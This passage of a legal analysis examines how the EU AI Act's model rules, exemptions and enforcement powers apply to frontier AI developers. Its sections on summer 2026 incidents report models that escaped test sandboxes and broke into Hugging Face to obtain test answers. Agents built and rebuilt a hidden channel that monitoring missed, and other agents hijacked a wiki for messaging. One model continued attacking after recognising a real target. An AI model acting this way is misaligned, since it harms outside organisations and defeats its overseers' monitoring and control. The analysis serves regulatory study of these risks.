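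Pistillo draws that line by analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model to have a fault in order to study it counts as scientific research, while finding ways to use chips more efficiently to train the next commercial model counts as product development.

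The analogy works for easy cases. Pistillo concedes that scale is a poor test, because CERN's particle collider is enormous and plainly scientific. EU data-protection law also counts applied and privately funded research as scientific. Still, a company whose model helps build its next commercial model would struggle to call that pure science. Safety researchers also worry most about this use, since people may lose the ability to understand or control what the models build.

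Even on Pistillo's reading, Article 2(8) excludes the research and testing that come before internal use. The case for coverage is therefore reasonable when staff in the EU use a systemic-risk model in their ordinary work, but much weaker when the company is only testing it. A court might also hesitate because Article 114 requires a link to trade between Member States, and duties on a model that nobody outside the company can buy do little for that trade.

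### Three models from one developer

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, has its headquarters in California and an office in Dublin, and already sells its 400-billion-parameter model in the EU.

Larkfield trains a larger model that it never intends to sell and uses it to speed up its own research. If only its staff in California have access, it probably has no duties under Chapter V for this model, however dangerous the model is. If it gives the model to engineers in Dublin as a coding assistant, the AI Office can rely on recital 97 to argue that the duties apply. Larkfield could avoid that argument by cutting off the Dublin office's access, which would not make the model safer. The AI Office might still learn that the model exists, because Larkfield's Model Report on the model it sells must describe how it plans to develop that model further, including with the help of other AI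 models.

Next, Larkfield releases a model in the United States and Japan but blocks customers in the EU. Chapter V does not apply, because Article 2(1)(a) requires market placement in the Union. Product law has always ignored goods sold only elsewhere, which is sensible for toys because they do not hurt people in other countries, but an attacker in Osaka could use Larkfield's model against a hospital in Lyon. If a Spanish firm builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat that firm as the model's provider, as long as Larkfield has clearly excluded the EU market. The Spanish firm could hardly assess the risks of a model it did not train.

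Larkfield is also working on a successor to the model it sells in the EU, as large developers usually are. Under the guidelines, everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run is part of the same model. If Larkfield creates the successor by training its current model further, the successor is a version of a model already on the market. Article 2(8) exempts only work before market placement, so it doesn't apply, and Article 55(1)(b) covers the successor's development.

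If Larkfield starts a new pre-training run instead, the successor is a new model and the company can claim the exclusion. The Commission would answer that Larkfield means to sell it in the EU and has had duties since the run began. In May 2026, the EU AI Act Newsletter reported a similar argument that the Act gives the AI Office a basis for some oversight of Anthropic's Mythos model if Anthropic plans to deploy it in the EU. But if Larkfield cancels the release after an accident, it can say that it never became the provider of that model. The legal outcome may then depend on the training history and release plans of a model that only Larkfield can see.

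### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Without being instructed to, the models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call the break-in the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public.

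OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. Küsters, who works on digital policy at the think tank CEP, summarises an August talk by two OpenAI employees. Copies of the models had been sharing information with one another through an internal tool, and OpenAI's monitoring missed it for roughly two months, until an unrelated outage revealed it. OpenAI closed the channel, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, which eventually led to the break-in.

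Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models did not break out of the test environment, which had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner. The models had been told that it had none. Three models entered the systems of three organisations and treated them as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database of real records and carried on after recognising that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. A research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

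According to Soares, Google said in September that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a test. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another.

### Whether the research exemption applies

In European officials' first public reaction, senior Commission officials wanted developers to have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported on 31 July. By October the AI Office had sent information requests to both companies, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act applies at all to models that escape a test environment.

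Küsters thinks the Act probably does not cover the OpenAI incident. The main model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, so Article 2(8) excludes the activity, and the duty to report serious incidents in Article 55(1)(c) assumes the model is already on the market. He calls the gap structural, because companies run the most demanding tests before release. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers also thought the exemption put testing outside the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, was more cautious, saying that experts had not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers over an unreleased model.

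A model's escape is hard to treat as market placement, which means supply in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face. Gori points out that under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He questions whether that should be enough for AI and asks whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent the escape.

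The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems are real, not simulated. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check conformity. OpenAI and Anthropic both meant to stay inside a simulation, so a court would have to stretch the definition to cover accidental contact with real systems.

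The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use such as the companies' testing might count as market placement, and that it would judge each incident separately. Treating testing as market placement is weak as a general theory, because Article 2(8) excludes testing and other activities before market placement from the Act, and that exclusion would be nearly empty if testing were itself a form of placement. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach did not give enough legal certainty.

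A theory about risk assessment is more promising. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal cases. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Neither the article nor the sources it cites set out the legal reasoning, but Article 55(1)(b) offers a basis for it. Both companies sell systemic-risk models in the EU, so they must assess and mitigate the risks of developing and using them. The Code they signed requires them to consider large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control. If a model already on the market was in the test, the company's own use of it there falls under the duty, and Article 2(8) does not apply because the testing came after market placement. The Commission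 would then not have to prove that the Act covers the unreleased models.

Such a case would not require serious damage either, because the duty is to assess and mitigate the risk. The Commission could point to the warnings that OpenAI's monitoring missed or, in a case against Anthropic, to the company's failure to check whether the test environment was really offline.

### The facts that decide it

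The strength of the theory depends on which models were on the EU market during the tests. The public record is incomplete for every model except perhaps Anthropic's research model.

| Model | Part in the incidents | Market status |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Took part in the Hugging Face break-in | Release delayed in June; apparently released by 21 July |
| OpenAI's unnamed model | Responsible for much of the activity | Unreleased |
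| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Reached a database of real records | Released by the spring, but the date of the test is unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Published harmful software | Uncertain; Anthropic paused the release of its Mythos models |
| Anthropic's research model | Entered one company's application, then stopped | Not intended for general release |

In OpenAI's case, GPT-5.6 Sol is the Commission's best link to a product on the market. Lawfare reports that OpenAI had delayed Sol's release at the US government's request. OpenAI's statement of 21 July described only the other model as "pre-release", which suggests that Sol was out by then. The statement does not show that customers in the EU could use Sol when the test began. If they could not, OpenAI can claim the exemption for both models.

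OpenAI has described the other model in two ways, and the difference affects which duties apply. In July it was an "even more capable pre-release model", but OpenAI's technical report calls it an "internal-only research model". The Commission would say that lifecycle duties had already begun for a pre-release model, because it is on its way to market. An internal-only model has no planned release and is closer to the exemption for scientific research. The label that a company chooses after an accident should not settle the question. Release plans, any notification to the Commission, and whether staff in the EU were already using the model for other work would be better evidence. The model's training history would also be better evidence, because under the guidelines a model developed from the same pre-training run as one on sale is the same model.

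Anthropic's position is harder to defend for Opus 4.7 than for its research model. ITPro reported that Opus 4.7 launched as a product with its own programme for security professionals. Anthropic says the earliest incidents date from April but has not published a date for each one. If Opus 4.7 was tested after its launch in the EU, Article 2(8) does not exempt the test. The research model is the clearest example of a model outside the Act. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes it as not intended for general release.

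The Commission has also asked whether the models hit organisations in the EU, according to Stanciuc. If they did, that would matter for how serious an incident was and whether the risk had effects in the Union. It would not bring an unreleased model under the Act, because Article 2(1)(a) depends on where a provider supplies a model, not where the model does harm. Both sets of incidents also happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to enforce Chapter V began.

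### Reporting before release

OpenAI has already reported incidents without waiting for the legal question to be settled. It told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. A future case might not involve a model as close to the market as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the break-in. OpenAI also filed a report on the German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that neither the company nor the Commission has explained which duty the report was meant to fulfil, or whether the models involved were on the market.

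Soares writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a required report on a further incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. If officials do regard that report as compulsory, they already apply the Act to at least some accidents in testing, though no court has considered whether they are right.

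Küsters wants the Commission to explain, in the Code or in guidance, how companies should report serious incidents in pre-release tests. Either would be quick, but neither could override Article 2(8) if a company refused to report. Lagodinsky wants the Act amended if the exemption turns out to cover models that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent is operating outside its test environment.

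American experience suggests that starting the duties earlier would not be enough by itself. California's law covers internal use, yet Arnold and Llerena doubt that its rules on incident reports, or the similar ones in New York and Illinois, required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody has been hurt, and extend the reporting rules to unreleased models.

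## How the AI Office enforces the duties

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. National authorities can order unsafe toys off the shelves, but they can only ask the Commission to act against a model. The Commission has had its full powers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 generally have one more year to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

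The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where talking is not enough. In these meetings, staff review a company's risk assessments and safeguards with the company. Companies probably speak more freely there than in a formal procedure, but outsiders cannot tell what officials asked for or what they got.

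### Information and testing

The mildest formal power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company may answer through its lawyers but remains responsible for their mistakes.

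Larkfield, the hypothetical developer that signed the Code, only has to include five random samples from each relevant test in its Model Report. If the samples from its biological-weapons test looked odd, the AI Office could ask for every transcript. It could also ask for the hardware records Larkfield used to estimate its training compute.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office, after consulting the AI Board, to test a model itself, either to check compliance when the company has provided insufficient information or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The office does not need to suspect a breach to investigate systemic risks. The 60-member scientific panel can prompt such an investigation with a qualified alert. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to the implementing rules in Springlex (2025), an unofficial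 online copy of EU laws.

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further, allowing officials to ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs, with access up to any level that employees have. Officials can also make the company stop logging their work, which prevents it from learning what they tested and training the model to pass. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

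An inspector can learn most of what matters about a toy by buying one, but an official who bought access to Larkfield's model would see only the version with its safeguards on. The Commission therefore needs the right to examine the model without them. It is less certain that the Commission can find people to do this. It may appoint outside experts, but must take into account any contracts they had with the provider in at least the previous 12 months. Few organisations can test for dangerous capabilities, and developers already hire many of them. The regulation doesn't automatically bar experts with such contracts, and the provider can object to an appointment.

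### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request three kinds of measure. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set out the basic duties and require providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. It can ask for safeguards if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are formally requests, a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

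The clause on compliance omits Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. If Larkfield failed to publish its training summary, the Commission could use the clause to tell it to do so. If Larkfield skipped its assessment of biological risk, the Commission could not use the clause and would have to evaluate the model and find serious concern, restrict the model, or fine Larkfield for the breach. The omission may be a drafting error, and the threat of a fine makes up for much of it, but it leaves the Commission without a simple corrective order for the duties that matter most to catastrophic risk.

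Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by changing their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law. Larkfield might promise to limit a dangerous function to vetted customers, and the Commission would get a safeguard within weeks or months instead of after years in court. The implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen proceedings if the company breaks its promise or the risk changes significantly.

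In urgent cases, the same regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including a ban on putting a model on the market, before it opens proceedings. This power may prove more useful than recall. The Commission needs only a provisional finding of infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. A company could dispute the legal basis, because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures and the Commission may not give itself new powers through an implementing act. The Commission would answer that the power is part of the "detailed arrangements" for proceedings that the Act asked it to write.

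Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the 2019 market surveillance regulation, which national inspectors follow for ordinary products. A recital in Springlex (2024) describes these rights as a safeguard in addition to the Act's own safeguards. Under Article 18, an authority must give exact reasons for a measure and explain how to appeal. It must also allow the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

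### What a recall can achieve

When a toymaker recalls a wooden train because its wheels come off, it stops sales, warns buyers and asks for the trains back. The EU's general product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires companies to contact affected buyers directly where they can and normally to offer a choice of at least two remedies among repair, replacement and refund. Some buyers will keep their trains, but each train returned removes a choking hazard.

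The Act's definition of recall does not cover models. If Larkfield runs its model on servers in California and sells access over the internet, a recall would presumably mean cutting off customers in the EU. That could work better than any toy recall, since one company could cut off every customer in an afternoon. It would hurt European firms whose products depend on the model. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) advises these firms to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate project risk and to test a fallback. He points out that American restrictions on two Anthropic models in June had already shown how fast access can end.

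Cutting off access in the EU would not stop someone elsewhere from using the model against a European target, and users inside the EU could disguise their location. Larkfield could also keep running the model for its own work, so a recall does little to reduce the risk that a developer loses control of a model on its own computers.

If Larkfield had published the weights, it could take down its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same. Commercial services in the EU would probably stop offering the model, which would protect most ordinary users. But Larkfield could not recover copies people had already downloaded. A train recall reduces the danger with each train returned, but if a model helps make a pathogen, one remaining copy in the wrong hands may be enough to cause serious harm.

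Theft of a model's weights is harder still to remedy, because the Commission can address its request only to the company that lost them. Recalling the model would take it away from paying customers but not from the thief. A recall might also do harm if defenders were using the model to find the weaknesses the thief was about to exploit. Reporting the theft within the Code's five days would be more useful, because others could then prepare.

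Recall therefore works best against harm that grows with the number of ordinary users, such as large-scale manipulation by a model hosted by its developer. For harm involving weapons, the Commission would usually need to act before release, when an interim ban could still keep the weights private.

### The size of a fine

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine may not exceed 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

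maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × annual turnover and €15 million

If Larkfield's turnover is €20 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of that, or €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, and notes that the EU's data-protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover and the Digital Services Act up to 6%.

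A provider can incur a fine for intentionally or negligently breaking the Act's rules on models, ignoring an information request or giving misleading information in response, refusing a measure, or denying access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum for withholding information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains only the higher one. A company therefore can't lower its maximum fine by hiding a breach instead of admitting it.

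Actual fines may be much lower. The Commission has to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and consider promises made under the Code. Article 101 refers to "periodic penalty payments", the daily charges that regulators use to force a company to comply, but does not empower the Commission to impose them. If Larkfield refused to hand over its model, the Commission would probably have to fine it, ask again, and fine it a second time if it still refused.

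The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. The company then has at least 21 days to answer in no more than 50 pages. The draft had allowed 14 days, which the industry association CCIA Europe (2026) called disproportionately tight. The Commission has five years to impose the fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach is continuing, from the day it ends. Each information request restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

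### From the first requests to the reported cases

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. He describes the document, titled "Simple request for information", as less simple than its title suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55.

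Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen described the safety questions two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The questions covered how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including firms that had not published the required summary of their training data. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, but did not name them.

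The first round of requests seems to have been aimed mostly at the companies officials knew least. Virkkunen said some providers received no request because the AI Office was already in close contact with them, and Cornelißen cites a report that the requests went mainly to firms outside the informal talks. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

Events in September made the Commission's language sharper. On 7 September, two days after OpenAI publicly confirmed its agents' use of the German wiki, the Commission said it had received the company's incident report. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it arrived. The date would help show whether the report was late, since OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks. On 11 September, researchers published details of the attack on RubyGems that OpenAI's agents had carried out in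 May. The same day, Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers the Commission's public mention of recall in connection with specific incidents new, though he thinks a recall is unlikely.

In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a report that Uuk summarises, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. News reports already described an investigation, as did Constantin on 17 October, citing Euronews. In December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

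On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or possibly in January. The Commission had not announced any by then. The AI Office can request information, test a model or require safeguards without opening proceedings. Opening them means the Commission is considering a fine.

A fine for the incidents themselves would raise a timing problem. The duties applied when the models broke into other companies' systems, but Article 101 did not apply until 2 August. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier criminal penalty than the one in force at the time of the offence, and companies would argue that the same protection covers large regulatory fines. The Commission's best answer would be that an inadequate risk assessment is a continuing breach, which lasts until the company corrects it. The companies' answers to its October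 question about what they had changed could help settle whether the breach continued. A fine for an overdue incident report in August or September would avoid the problem, provided that the Act required the report.

The Digital Services Act gives some idea of the likely pace of enforcement. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, and that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, in December 2025, two years after the case began.

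American reaction may slow enforcement further. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers firmly, including Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

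### Staff and evidence

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people in late July. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. The three counts of the specialist team are all around 40 and may differ because they were taken on different dates.

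By outside estimates, that team supervises the companies behind more than 30 systemic-risk models. Since the AI Omnibus, the AI Office also supervises many of the products those companies build. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Touzet suggests concentrating the existing staff on the few developers of the most capable models. That seems sensible, since a group that understands one company's tests is more likely to find a mistake than one person reading reports from many companies.

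With a small staff, the AI Office has to rely heavily on what companies declare. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance complains in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that almost everything known about that break-in came from OpenAI, the company responsible. Parliament's negotiator Brando Benifei said the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI also notified the AI Office, so Benifei's point depends on whether the notification came before the blog post. But Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently, and if it had not, officials might have had only OpenAI's account.

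The AI Office can check a declaration by testing the model. The signatories of November's open letter want it to move from information requests to evaluations and, where needed, to fines and removing models from the market. By early December the Office had not announced an evaluation under Article 92. According to Cornelißen, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. ENISA cannot enforce Chapter V, but its work suggests that some European officials can get access to the strongest models without a legal dispute.

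### Complaints and claims by others

People outside the Commission can also bring breaches to light or seek a remedy in court.

| Route | Who can use it | Reach over the model duties |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Anyone | None: it covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to a provider | Full |
| Downstream complaint | Companies that build AI systems on the model | Full: Articles 53 to 55 |
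| Representative action | Approved consumer organisations | Probable, if a breach could harm consumers |
| Product liability claim | Injured individuals | Indirect, as evidence of a defect |

According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, complaints made through the AI Office's complaint tool must concern an AI system that the Office supervises directly, such as one built by the developer of its underlying model. Someone could therefore use the tool to complain that ChatGPT does not tell people they are talking to a machine, but not that OpenAI had failed to test whether the underlying model would help with weapons. The AI Office can still follow up tips it receives in other ways.

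Employees are better placed to know about a missing test. The whistleblower tool opened in November 2025 and accepts reports from staff, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). It is the only one of the AI Office's three channels that allows anonymity, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Legal protection against retaliation did not begin until August 2026, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* warned when the tool opened. The tool is probably the most valuable of the outside routes for exposing a hidden failure in a laboratory.

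Companies that build on a model can allege any breach of Articles 53 to 55, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to identify themselves and give reasons. The Danish logistics firm that runs its ordering system on Larkfield's model might notice poor documentation, but it would probably not know whether Larkfield had tested the model for biological risks. It might also hesitate to accuse a supplier it cannot easily replace. If its complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the firm's views before closing them.

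Article 110 adds the AI Act to the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions under Directive (EU) 2020/1828. An approved organisation can ask a court to stop a breach that harms or may harm consumers' collective interests, without proving that anyone has lost money. Because the list covers the whole Act, Chapter V appears to fall within it, and a court order to stop a breach suits a duty to assess risk better than a claim for damages. A provider would object that Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the chapter. The organisation would also struggle to prove that Larkfield's assessment was inadequate without seeing the report Larkfield sent to the AI Office, although the directive lets courts order disclosure of evidence.

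The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from a defective product even if they were not careless, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A model inside another firm's system can count as a component, so its developer may share liability. Models already on the market by that date stay under the 1985 rules, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

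Victims do not have to be customers to sue. If attackers used a model to shut down a hospital's systems and a patient died, the family could sue the developer, and the attackers' part in the death would not reduce the developer's liability. The family would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the death. Under the directive, courts presume a defect when a product does not meet mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent that kind of damage. Lawyers will probably argue over whether Article 55 is such a requirement, because it regulates how a company assesses its model more than how safe the model must be. Courts would also consider a recall or other safety measure by the Commission when judging whether the model was defective.

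The directive does not cover the case that started the Commission's inquiries. A company can escape liability by showing that it never put the product on the market, which would protect the developer of an unreleased model. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for professional purposes at all. Hugging Face, as a company, would have to sue under national law and prove fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

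## Whether product-safety law suits catastrophic risk

Legal scholars have criticised the Act's reliance on product-safety law since the Commission published its draft in 2021. Most focused on fundamental rights, because the draft did not cover general-purpose models and few people were then discussing catastrophic risk from AI in legal journals. Only some of their arguments also apply to catastrophic risk.

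### The mismatch with fundamental rights

Almada and Petit (2025), in *Between the Rock of Product Safety and the Hard Place of Fundamental Rights*, describe the Act as a hybrid of two traditions of EU law. They warn that the Act can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. They organise their criticism around three themes from the study of law and technology: the pacing problem, the regulatory lens and institutional path dependence.

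Product-safety law treats safety as a matter of degree, so a lift that fails once in ten million trips may be safe enough. By contrast, Kaminski and Selbst (2026) point out in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that EU law on rights usually depends on whether someone has violated a right, not on how much measurable harm followed. An employer that rejects applicants because of their religion breaks the law even if it does so rarely. Ho-Dac (2023) notes in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* that health and safety are classic aims of the New Legislative Framework, whereas fundamental rights had no precedent in it.

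Catastrophic risk is the easier case on this point. A pandemic or a poisoned water supply harms life and health, which product law has always protected, and it makes sense to call one such risk larger than another. If product law fits catastrophic risk badly, the reasons must be the size of the harm, how hard it is to predict and whether it can be undone.

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than law. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) treats the late addition of general-purpose models to the Act as a clear example. The problem is worse for catastrophic risk than for toy safety. A ten-year-old standard on small parts still prevents choking because children's throats have not changed, but a test of whether a model can help with a pathogen may be useless for the model's successor within months. Legislators responded with an adjustable compute threshold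 and a code of practice, an approach that Carey argues lets companies decide much of what the law requires.

The "regulatory lens" is the legal category through which lawmakers view a technology, and it makes some features easy to see while hiding others. A 2023 version of the article described this theme as a mismatch between means and ends. Kaminski and Selbst write that the Act treats AI systems like elevators or children's toys, although many of them work more like bureaucracies that make decisions about people. Viewing a general-purpose model as a product draws attention to its supplier, customers and release date, and away from its developer's laboratory, computers and staff and the danger that arises there before release.

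Path dependence means that institutions keep working as they have in the past. Kaminski and Selbst expect bodies trained in product safety to do most of the enforcing of the high-risk rules. Finland, for example, planned to use its existing Transport and Communications Agency. This is a serious concern for a job applicant with a discrimination complaint, but it hardly applies to Chapter V, which bypasses national authorities. The AI Office was new, and it hired technical staff to evaluate models. Product law's influence on Chapter V is in the text, above all in the link to placing models on the market.

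*Retroactive implementation*, an article on the Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, argues that product safety suits hazards that technical and procedural measures can control, which excludes many human rights violations. By that test, product-safety law suits some catastrophic risks better than others. Developers know several measures that make it harder to get weapons advice from a model or to steal its weights, though none is perfect. But nobody has yet shown a method that reliably keeps a very capable model under human direction, so a duty to apply the right measures against loss of control assumes measures that may not exist.

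### Criticism of the 2021 draft

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), the best-known early analysis, argued that the real rule-making would take place in the standards bodies, because following a harmonised standard is cheaper and less legally risky for a company than interpreting the law itself. Even technical standards contain value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable, but consumer groups have little money for standard-setting and most communities affected by AI have no experience of it.

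That criticism persisted after the move from standards to a code. Kaminski and Selbst report that more than a thousand participants contributed to the Code of Practice, but that model developers had privileged access to the latest drafts. The Code lets each developer judge what risk is acceptable, whereas a standard for trampolines sets the same requirements for every manufacturer.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also saw early that language models did not fit the Act's categories. They wondered whether GPT-3 would have to end every message with the hashtag "#bot", because the draft made providers responsible for telling people they were dealing with a machine.

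Their objection to the "cliff edge" has received less attention in the debate on catastrophic risk than it deserves. The draft covered all AI systems but imposed substantial duties on only a few, and a Member State that wanted to regulate the others could find that EU law prevented it. The final Act has a similar structure. If a government set safety conditions on the sale of a specialised protein-design tool that neither Chapter V nor the high-risk rules cover, the seller could argue that the Act had already harmonised the field and that the tool must circulate freely, and the government would have to contest this in court, though it might win.

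Other scholars say the Act is not truly risk-based. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but sorts models by training compute and capability, which measure neither. Carey adds that the Act classifies a model as either posing systemic risk or not, and so loses the proportionality that its levels of risk were meant to provide. The criticism is accurate about the classification but matters less for the duties, since the Code's tiers and safeguards vary with what a model can do. Legislators also could not easily have done better, because nobody had a credible figure for the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic.

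### Accepting some risk in return for benefits

Providers of high-risk systems have to reduce risks until the "residual risk" is acceptable. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Kaminski and Selbst find the same attitude in recalls, which imply that some harm is tolerable before the authorities step in. Developers that follow the Code also have to decide whether systemic risk is acceptable, and an opponent could say that no benefit from a chatbot justifies any chance of mass death.

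The best reply to the objection that product-safety law accepts some risk is that all regulation of dangerous technology does. Nuclear power stations operate under strict safety law with a small remaining chance of a meltdown. A rule that demanded zero risk would amount to a ban on capable models. Legislators who wanted such a ban could also impose it through product law, since the AI Act already bans certain practices and the EU has banned whole products, such as oral tobacco.

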